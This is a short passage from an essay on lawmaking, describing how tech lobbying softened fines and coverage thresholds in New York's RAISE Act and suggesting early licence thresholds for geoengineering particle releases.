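Companies can also influence a law before it passes. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $30 million for later ones. It also defined large developers by how much they had spent on computing, which would have covered a laboratory with rich backers and no sales. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the governor negotiated lower fines and the revenue threshold. Some of the changes had a legitimate reason, because matching California's law makes compliance simpler, but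 the changes also suited the industry.

Rules can arrive late even when nobody opposes them. Legislators could reduce the delay by setting a threshold before anyone is ready to cross it. For geoengineering, they could require a licence to release more than, say, one tonne of reflective particles a year. Harvard's proposed two-kilogram release would have needed only a public notice, while any serious attempt to cool the planet would need approval. Officials could postpone deciding whether cooling is a good idea. They would need inspectors who could measure a release, and other countries would need similar laws.
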